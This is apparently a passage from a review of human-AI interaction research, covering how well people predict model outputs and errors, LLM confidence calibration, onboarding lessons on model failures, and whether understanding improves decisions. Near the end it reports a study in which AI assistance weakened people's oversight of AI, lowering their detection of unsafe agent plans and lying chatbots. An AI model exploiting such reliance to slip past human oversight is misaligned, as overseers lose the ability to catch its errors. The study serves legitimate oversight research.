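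Participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs with the tree in view, but only 63.9% of each from memory. Participants given the weights did about equally well with or without them in view. When both groups worked from memory, the weights group did better on wine (72.3% to 63.9%). When both had their explanations in view, the tree group did better on mushrooms (78.7% to 65.6%), where simple weights described the data less well.

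These results also show that hiding the explanation is the right choice when a test is meant to measure what people have learned, rather than how well they can read the explanation. A loan officer who will always have the tree on the screen may only need to read it. Even reading it is harder than it looks. Another 300 people did not take part because they failed a basic comprehension check.

In the counterfactual trials with wine, people given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people given trees 26.8%. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are inherently harder than forward ones. That is plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the gap between the two tasks, because a guess between two outputs is right half the time, while a random change to a wine is usually less likely than that to reverse the output.

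The researchers had 24 students think aloud to find out how people reached their answers. Some did rough arithmetic with the weights. Others remembered only whether an attribute counted for or against an output, and checked whether its value was high or low. When they had to reverse an output, some repeated a change they had made before, whether or not it suited the new case.

Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer model of these habits, called CoXAM. It stores weights and branches as separate memories, which it recalls more easily if it has used them often and recently. For a decision based on weights, it calculates how clearly the attributes point one way:

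e = |Σ wᵢxᵢ| / Σ |wᵢxᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the value of an attribute and wᵢ its weight. If three attributes contribute +3, +2 and −1, then e is 4/6, or about 0.67, and the simulated person will probably answer correctly. If they contribute +3, −2 and −1, then e is 0, and the simulated person has to guess. CoXAM chooses between strategies by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time it takes:

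value of a strategy = chance of being right − γ × expected time,

where γ is higher for people who are less willing to spend time.

After the researchers adjusted CoXAM to each participant, its average accuracy in the 12 forward conditions was typically within about two percentage points of people's. In the counterfactual conditions, it was within about five and a half. Because the researchers adjusted CoXAM to the same people's answers, these results show that it can describe behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it can forecast the results of a new experiment.

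The simulations suggest why some people did badly. For wine, where the numbers were large, rough arithmetic was right only 48.1% of the time, while the looser high-or-low impression was right 73.3% of the time. A tutorial might therefore teach people not to calculate. In the counterfactual trials with trees, CoXAM attributed about 43% of answers to repeating an earlier change. These figures are estimates from the simulations, which Rawshan and colleagues say designers should use to form hypotheses and then test them on people.

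### From classifiers to language models

The networks in Hase and Bansal's income task and in the wine and mushroom study were tiny by current standards. The image classifiers were larger but date from the mid-2010s, and participants only had to choose between two labels. It is hard to say how far any of these results apply to chatbots.

Researchers have since applied the counterfactual test to language models, mostly with yes-or-no questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a question and a language model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants predicted first without the model's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

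The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Hong and Roth also used language models as stand-ins for people, and the measured benefit depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the questions and on how capable the stand-in was. The people in the study predicted the outputs of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of test to compare a language model's own reasons with attributions put into words.

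World knowledge is a bigger problem here than with wines or leaves. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer, not give their own opinion, but someone who knows about cheetahs will still do well if the model is usually right. As language models become more accurate, people can predict more of their answers just by knowing the truth, and it becomes harder to collect enough errors to balance the test.

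People also disagree about when an explanation supports a prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that explains its answer to a question about which animal lives longer by comparing lifespans. Some people think this tells them how the model will answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?". Others think it doesn't, because the explanation never mentions the lifespan of turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore asked people to predict only when the explanation logically implies an answer, and measured precision, the share of those predictions that matched the model's answers. Hase and Bansal had instead required a prediction for every item, because otherwise an explanation that covers very few cases can score well. For example, its precision could be 95% even if people could make a prediction for only one question in 50.

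### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even in a well-designed test, a correct prediction doesn't show what the person was thinking. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), Mertes, Karle and colleagues told 113 people about an imaginary AI system that detects forged historical documents. The system called a document forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and was on light or medium-coloured parchment. Some participants saw explanations that changed only irrelevant details, such as the document's year, to show that the output stayed the same.

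Participants predicted the system's output for eight documents and then said which features it used. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted. But the people who had seen only the irrelevant details change were significantly better at identifying which features mattered, mainly because they understood the role of parchment colour. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because Mertes and colleagues moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, and only about 45 people seem to have remained in the other three groups.

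The forgery rules still show how a prediction test can miss a false belief. Suppose someone thinks colour is irrelevant and every document of up to 150 words is forged. They will be wrong only about dark documents of 51 to 150 words. If only one of the eight test documents is like this, they will score seven out of eight, the same as a person who knows the rules and makes one slip. To tell these two people apart, the researcher has to include more documents on which the false rule and the true one give different answers, or, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend, ask for the reason for each prediction.

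## Experiments on anticipating where a system will fail

The experiments on output prediction tested what Ana can do. Other researchers have tested what Ben can do, which is predict where a system will fail. How well people do this depends partly on whether the errors follow a pattern they can learn.

### Errors that people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (not the 2025 paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*), varied an AI system's errors and studied how people dealt with them. Participants played a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. Participants could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost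 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so knowing about factories didn't help. To earn much, participants had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One participant, for example, first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those as well. After about 45 rounds and another mistake on a red one, the participant worked out that colour didn't matter.

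Participants earned more when one simple description, such as "red squares", covered all the errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors fit the pattern. In three versions of the game, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside the pattern and always right outside it, and the share of people making the best choice rose towards 100% as they played. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, and the share stayed close to 50%.

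The fourth version may exaggerate the difficulty. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Someone who had learned the pattern but disliked risk might have pressed the button anyway. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably also excluded some who had tried to learn and failed. The overall level of success is therefore less certain than the differences between versions.

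Real systems often look inconsistent because they use information that their users can't see. Two résumés may look the same on the hiring manager's screen but differ in file format, and the software garbles only one. The fox classifier's mistakes may have had a similar cause. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are simpler and more consistent, because users may catch more of those errors.

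### Generalising from a few answers

Marvin did one task, and participants saw dozens of its answers. A language model can do so many tasks that people have to predict how well it will do most of them from its performance on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic.

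For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. The model predicts that people revise their estimate for 46% of pairs after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also seem to take difficulty into account. A wrong answer to an easy question makes them doubt that the system can answer a hard one, while a right answer hardly affects what they expect.

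The tasks that are hard for language models differ from those that are hard for people, so this sensible way to judge a student can mislead when applied to a model. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about how much of their income people spend, which led participants to expect it to get a sum with brackets right, but it got the sum wrong. It also tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle and failed on another with almost the same wording. Researchers call such abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how users may struggle to use a model productively, even if it performs well on average, when they can't tell where it is reliable.

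Vafa and colleagues then asked which language models best fit people's expectations. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the probability of success that a person would give it after seeing another answer. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where a larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so the final score lies between 0 and 1. Each α corresponds to a level of caution. With α = 1, a person uses the model when they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with α = 99 they use it only when they are at least 99% sure.

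| Model | Person needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the lowest level of caution and the worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model's successes may trust it with all of mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than the first model's user.

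The table is weaker evidence than the example. At 99%, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 60% chance of success on the questions it failed. They gave Alpaca about the same. The two scores differ by 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score also doesn't improve when a model makes fewer mistakes, so a hospital that put the same questions to both models would still get more wrong answers from Alpaca. Finally, BERT produced the probabilities by imitating the survey answers, and nobody in the study decided whether to use a model. The study is firmer evidence that one observed answer did little to help people tell where any of the eight models would fail.

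People learn more from a longer record, but they learn slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed across three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers compared people's beliefs about its accuracy with those of an ideal reasoner, who treats an initial belief as a number of imaginary past cases and adds the real ones. For example, someone whose initial belief is equivalent to six successes and four failures starts at 60%. After seeing nine right answers out of ten, they should move to 15 out of 20, or 75%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would take them to about 67%.

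They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 percentage points more accurate a person believed the AI to be at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. The survey's participants mostly ignored what they saw, but they saw only one answer and judged only one question. A run of good grammar corrections seems to raise a person's general opinion of a system, which then makes them trust its travel plans more.

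In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw it fail on complex ones (25 cents).

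If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by 6 cents, while this value fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have disliked gambling, but it fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept strange errors if the pattern is clear. For example, people use a calculator without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know exactly what it can do.

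In both of these 2026 experiments, the researchers decided where the AI would fail, as with Marvin. This design makes the effect of a pattern easy to measure, but it can't show whether a current language model's errors have a pattern that people could learn.

### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Once a language model has answered, the user can also judge from its wording whether the answer is likely to be wrong. This is error detection, but it can make up for poor anticipation if the model sounds less sure when it is wrong.

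*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it gives each possible answer and which users don't normally see. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with the model's explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were hard, and the researchers chose them to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

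The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | A small version of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading its answers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

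The models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors, but very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. Readers could not make up for this with their own knowledge. When they rejected a model's answer to one of these questions, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

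In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the answers. Readers were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's probability, the readers' AUC improved. This suggests that models could help people by expressing doubt when their probabilities are low, although selecting ratings afterwards is weaker evidence than giving people a model that does this.

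Newer models still express confidence that is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters scored 5,620 answers to factual questions and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Whether an answer expressed doubt predicted its correctness only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested commercially available models and found that their stated confidence was too high on average, especially on hard tasks, and too low on the easiest.

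Asking a model beforehand whether it will succeed is also unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several models, when asked this about 1,140 programming tasks, all overestimated their success rates. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do, so their forecasts may help users decide which outputs to check first.

### Teaching people where a model fails

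If people learn slowly by watching and the model doesn't warn them, somebody could tell them where it fails. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system to do this. The process has four stages:

1. Collect cases and record where the AI was right or wrong.
2. Have software find groups of similar cases where people should change how much they rely on the AI, and describe each group in words.
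3. Turn the descriptions into advice, and teach it.
4. Test whether the lessons worked.

In the second stage, the software turns each case into a list of numbers, with similar cases getting similar numbers. It then searches for groups of similar cases where people would gain most by relying on the AI more, or less, than they usually do. A language model writes a description of each group, and the software looks for counterexamples. One group consisted of road pictures taken at night on empty motorways. The first description mentioned the motorway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of cars. The software found a similar picture that was outside the group and showed a busy street. After further comparisons, the description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

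The researchers automated this step because people are not good at it. When participants in the group's earlier study had to describe the regions themselves, only half got them right, and that half performed better.

The lessons resemble those in a language-learning app. The person tries a case, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the description of the whole group, the advice and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

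Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, which had about 50 people in each version, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures. In the second, participants answered, with help from GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Everyone received general information about the AI's accuracy, but only some had lessons.

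| Accuracy | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised team accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points for traffic lights but made no difference on MMLU. The researchers offer two reasons for the second result. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes admitted that it couldn't answer, which already warned people. People were also about 20 points less accurate than the AI, so they often had no better answer of their own.

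The second reason made the test very unlikely to detect a benefit, even if the lessons had taught people exactly where GPT-3.5 fails. Suppose a fifth of the questions belong to groups where the AI is right 40% of the time and people are right 50% of the time. A person who learned to recognise every such question and answer it without the AI would gain 10 points on those questions, or 2 points overall. Participants varied so much that a difference had to be nearly 5 points to count as significant.

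### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, went through the four stages to find where the MMLU lessons had failed. They first asked whether there was anything to teach, since a model's errors might be scattered over too many kinds of question for anyone to remember.

They use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Let G be the group of cases that fit the pattern, W all the cases the model gets wrong, and C all those it gets right. With vertical bars for the number of cases in a set and ∩ for the cases that belong to both sets,

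coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|.

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. Ben's pattern was self-employed applicants. The bank's model made 10 errors in total, and eight of them were among the 12 self-employed applicants. The pattern's coverage is 8/10, or 80%, which is also Ben's hit rate, and its error ratio is 8/4, or 2. "All applicants" would have 100% coverage, but its error ratio would be only 10/90, or 0.11, and the advice would be useless.

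Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, where the model is wrong on one case in three. They add that a hospital might want warnings about much rarer errors. GPT-3.5's errors on MMLU had patterns that people could be taught. Every mathematics subject exceeded the threshold, as did two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of the errors on the health questions.

The researchers next tested whether the automatic search was at fault. They ran four methods on groups that people had already labelled, such as "abstract algebra", and had another language model rate how well each generated description matched the label, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The search method from the original study scored between 2.4 and 3.25. For abstract algebra, it produced "complex mathematical problem-solving", which would also fit many other questions. A method that just gave a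 language model the list of errors and asked what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5. A method's rating doesn't fall if it also produces false patterns, so even a high score doesn't guarantee good lessons.

### Twenty people before and after the lessons

The last stage to check was the measure of success. Stringham and colleagues gave 20 people the same kind of MMLU questions and lessons as in the original study. Instead of answering each question, participants said whether they would use the AI for it, would not use it, or were uncertain. They did this for 20 questions, took the lessons, and then repeated the same 20 questions.

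This time the lessons seemed to work. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, by an average across all participants of 0.88 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. The lessons used the descriptions from the original study, so the poor quality of those descriptions can't fully explain the earlier null result, and team accuracy must have failed to reflect at least some of what people learned.

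The improvement was very uneven:

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that no lesson covered | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

No lesson covered moral scenarios, but one taught that the model does well on sociology, and participants apparently assumed that this extended to moral questions. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. They also seem to have wrongly applied a warning about calculations to statistics and machine learning. A lesson therefore has to make clear which cases it doesn't cover, for instance by showing a moral question alongside the sociology ones.

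The row for the five questions that no lesson covered casts doubt on the overall result. The expected answer to these was "uncertain", but before the lessons nobody could have known which questions the lessons would leave out, so a low score was almost inevitable. If these five counted like the others, the rise from 0% to 63% would by itself add about 16 percentage points to the overall score. The average gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate background in computer science and 20 points for the rest. Much of that gain may therefore come from learning which answers were expected.

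The study also had no group that answered twice without lessons. Participants saw the same questions both times and could think about them during the lessons, so the study doesn't show how well they would do on new ones. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried to recruit online workers, but even after rewriting the task instructions, they trusted only two of six to have understood them. Ordinary users might learn less, although the participants who knew less about computing did gain more. A better test would use new questions and a control group, and report hits and false alarms separately.

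### When the model changes

Stringham and colleagues taught people about GPT-3.5 when it was already an old model. They also compared it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released little more than a year after GPT-3.5, on 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. Five skills passed the error-ratio threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one passed for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2%. At least four of the five warnings a careful teacher would have given about GPT-3.5 were therefore out of date for GPT-4o. The study didn't follow any pattern through successive versions, so it doesn't show how long a typical warning stays accurate.

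An outdated warning can do more harm than no warning. Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that makes three errors in 100 instead of 10, and only one of the three concerns a self-employed applicant. If Ben leaves the outputs alone, 97 are right. If he keeps reversing the 12 outputs for self-employed applicants, he corrects one error and introduces 11, leaving 87 right. He got 94 right with the old model, so he now does worse with a more accurate one.

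An update can also introduce errors in places where people have learned to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which a more accurate model reduced team performance for this reason. They recommend measuring an update's compatibility with the old version as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. Developers can include this measure in training, though this somewhat reduces accuracy. The measure counts only new errors, so it would not have helped Ben, who needed to be told that the old ones were gone.

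Without such a notice, people have to find out for themselves, and the evidence on slow learning suggests that this will take a while. It is particularly hard for someone who avoids the system because of a warning, because they never see that it has improved.

Some patterns of failure probably last longer because they depend more on the question than on one model's quirks. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when the researchers left out details that made clear what a question referred to. Every model also failed more often on specialist questions than on general ones. Users can recognise both vague and specialist questions before asking them, and can add the missing details to the vague ones.

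As models improve, even a reliable pattern predicts fewer errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of all questions and 10% of specialist ones. Specialist questions are then five times as risky as average, but the model still answers nine out of ten of them correctly. A person can use such a pattern to decide which answers to check, but it is no longer enough reason to reject an answer.

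## Whether better prediction leads to better decisions

Knowing how a system behaves helps a hiring manager or loan officer only if it changes what they decide. A few experiments have measured both understanding and decisions, and the two were much less closely linked than most researchers in the field assume.

### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of the apartment's features.

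In the first experiment, about 1,000 people each saw one of four versions of the model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price, so people received the same advice and differed only in what they could see of the model. Another 252 people had no model.

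For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed the model's price, then saw it, then estimated what the apartment had sold for. Write m for the model's price, uₘ for the participant's guess at it and uₐ for their own estimate. Then

- |m − uₘ| measures how badly they predicted the model;
- |m − uₐ| measures how far they departed from its advice.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates best. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model's estimates were more accurate on average than people's own.

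The last two apartments tested whether people noticed large mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same apartment with one. People who saw the weights had the information they needed to spot this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see them. On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the model's price by similar amounts. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

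In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is a person's first estimate and u₂ their final one. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Again, people gave the simple visible model no more weight than the complicated hidden one. This time, however, those who saw the weights corrected the large mistakes as well as everyone else did.

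Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who did not, but the difference was no longer significant among those who were warned. This fits the distraction explanation, although the researchers also told people in the warning to take the unusual combination into account, which may have encouraged everyone to distrust the model's price.

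Seeing a model's weights did not make people better at correcting it in any of the four experiments, though it did not always make them worse. The researchers themselves used the weights to work out where the model would fail, and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that. But they were looking for failures and had plenty of time, while their participants were trying to price an apartment.

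### Predicting an AI's answer and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks directly. Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged 75% of them correctly. In the first, 183 people saw how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of the meal's nutrients. In the second, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

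For half of the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who trusted this version more, prediction experiment | 58% | 42% |
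| People who trusted this version more, decision experiment | 35% | 65% |

In real decisions, people with the photographs overruled the AI's mistakes significantly more often, although most of them trusted the ingredient list more. A designer who ran only the prediction experiment would miss this difference and conclude that the two explanations were equally good.

Buçinca and colleagues think people put more effort into predicting the AI's answer, which requires studying the explanation, than into making a decision, which they can do by simply accepting the recommendation. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction experiment had. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely. If so, think-aloud studies may overstate how much ordinary users benefit from an explanation.

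The evidence on mistakes is fairly thin because each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They compared only one pair of explanations, so the study shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters, but not how often this happens.

### Measuring understanding, weak spots and results separately

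In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 participants a model with faults they could find and correct. The model predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the season. The researchers trained it on too little data, so that it made implausible predictions such as higher demand in strong winds. Charts showed how each feature affected the prediction. Some participants could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers.

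After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted rentals for new cases without feedback or assistance. They then answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about how the model behaved and the other about where it went badly wrong, for example at which wind speeds.

| | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 99 | 121 for the model alone |
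| Correct answers about how the model behaves | about 48% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers about where it is weak | about 33% | 17% by guessing |

Participants beat the model even though they could identify only a third of its weak regions. They may not have needed to identify more, because anyone who knows that people cycle less in a gale can lower a prediction that looks too high without knowing which part of the model is wrong. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate knowledge of the model from this kind of common sense. Every participant also had both the charts and the feedback, so the study doesn't show how much either contributed.

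The chatbot made no significant difference to any of the three measures. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study but don't expect the larger sample to change this, because the differences they saw were small. That is too confident, because a pilot study with 42 people could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Another 2026 experiment, with 917 people, tested reliability cards, which tell users how reliable an AI system is. The cards improved people's estimates of the system's competence, but the experiment did not show that they improved task performance.

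### How an average hides missed errors

Overall accuracy can also hide an important effect. In the experiment with the meals, people with the photographs were 15 percentage points better at catching the AI's mistakes than people with the ingredient list. But the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy, about 74% and 73%, because the AI was wrong only a quarter of the time and people with the ingredient list did slightly better when it was right.

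*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four responses to advice. People can follow right advice, override wrong advice, follow wrong advice or override right advice. When there are only two possible answers, the first two responses lead to correct decisions, so team accuracy counts both. It can therefore stay the same when people follow more of the right advice but override less of the wrong advice.

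This seems to have happened in the largest recent study of the question, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Participants answered 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. The researchers counted the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

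Some participants worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy was 62.5% for people working alone and 61.7% for people who saw the candidate answers. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, accuracy was 20.6% with the candidate answers, compared with 36.7% without them.

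Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, which makes it possible to work out what happened in a typical 1,000:

| Correct human answers | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People with help got 48 more questions right where Sonnet was right than people who worked alone, and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so their total was only eight lower. But the 48 extra answers add little for someone who already has Sonnet's answers, while the 56 lost ones would have corrected its mistakes. A perfect referee who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the people had found it would get 780 questions right using people who worked alone (653 + 127), but only 724 using people who had help.

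A second kind of help looks better on average but has the same fault. Google's Gemini broke each question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall human accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These cases matter most to some overseers. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, people judged 89.7% correctly when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, although the help made them better at recognising safe plans.

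The study has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random, so they describe the differences as observational. They also classified questions by whether the models answered them correctly on their own, but participants did not always see those same answers. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. Some of the large fall from 36.7% to 20.6% may come from these weaknesses.

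A person who distrusts all advice will resist bad advice, so catching more mistakes isn't always a sign of skill. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% for non-experts on an art task, and from 51% to 44% for professionals on a dermatology task. On the art task, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

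### What an explanation can be worth

None of these results shows how large a benefit was possible. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about her paper with Guo and Ustun, Jessica Hullman argues that researchers should work this out before testing an explanation on people. To do so, they need to specify the decision, the options, what the person knows when choosing, and how good or bad each outcome is. The value of an explanation is then how much it improves the decisions.

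The bank's model is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants. Suppose each wrong decision costs the bank $1,000. A thorough check of one application costs $200 and always reveals the right decision. Ben knows that eight of the errors are among the 12 self-employed applicants.

| What the loan officer does | Cost of checks | Cost of wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model every time | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
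| Checks the 12 self-employed applicants | $2,400 | $2,000 | $4,400 |
| Reverses the model's answer for those 12 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Checks all 100 applicants | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Without Ben's knowledge, the best choice is to follow the model, which costs $10,000. With his knowledge, the best choice costs $4,400, so the knowledge is worth $5,600. Ana can predict all 100 outputs but doesn't know which are wrong, so she follows the model and loses $10,000. Her skill is worth nothing in this decision because she sees the outputs anyway, though it would help an applicant decide whether to apply.

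The value of Ben's knowledge also depends on what he can do with it. If a check cost $400, checking the 12 applicants would bring the total to $6,800, and he would do better to reverse the model's answers. If the model had many possible answers, he couldn't reverse the one it gave. In that case, once a check cost more than about $667, he would do best to ignore what he knew and follow the model.

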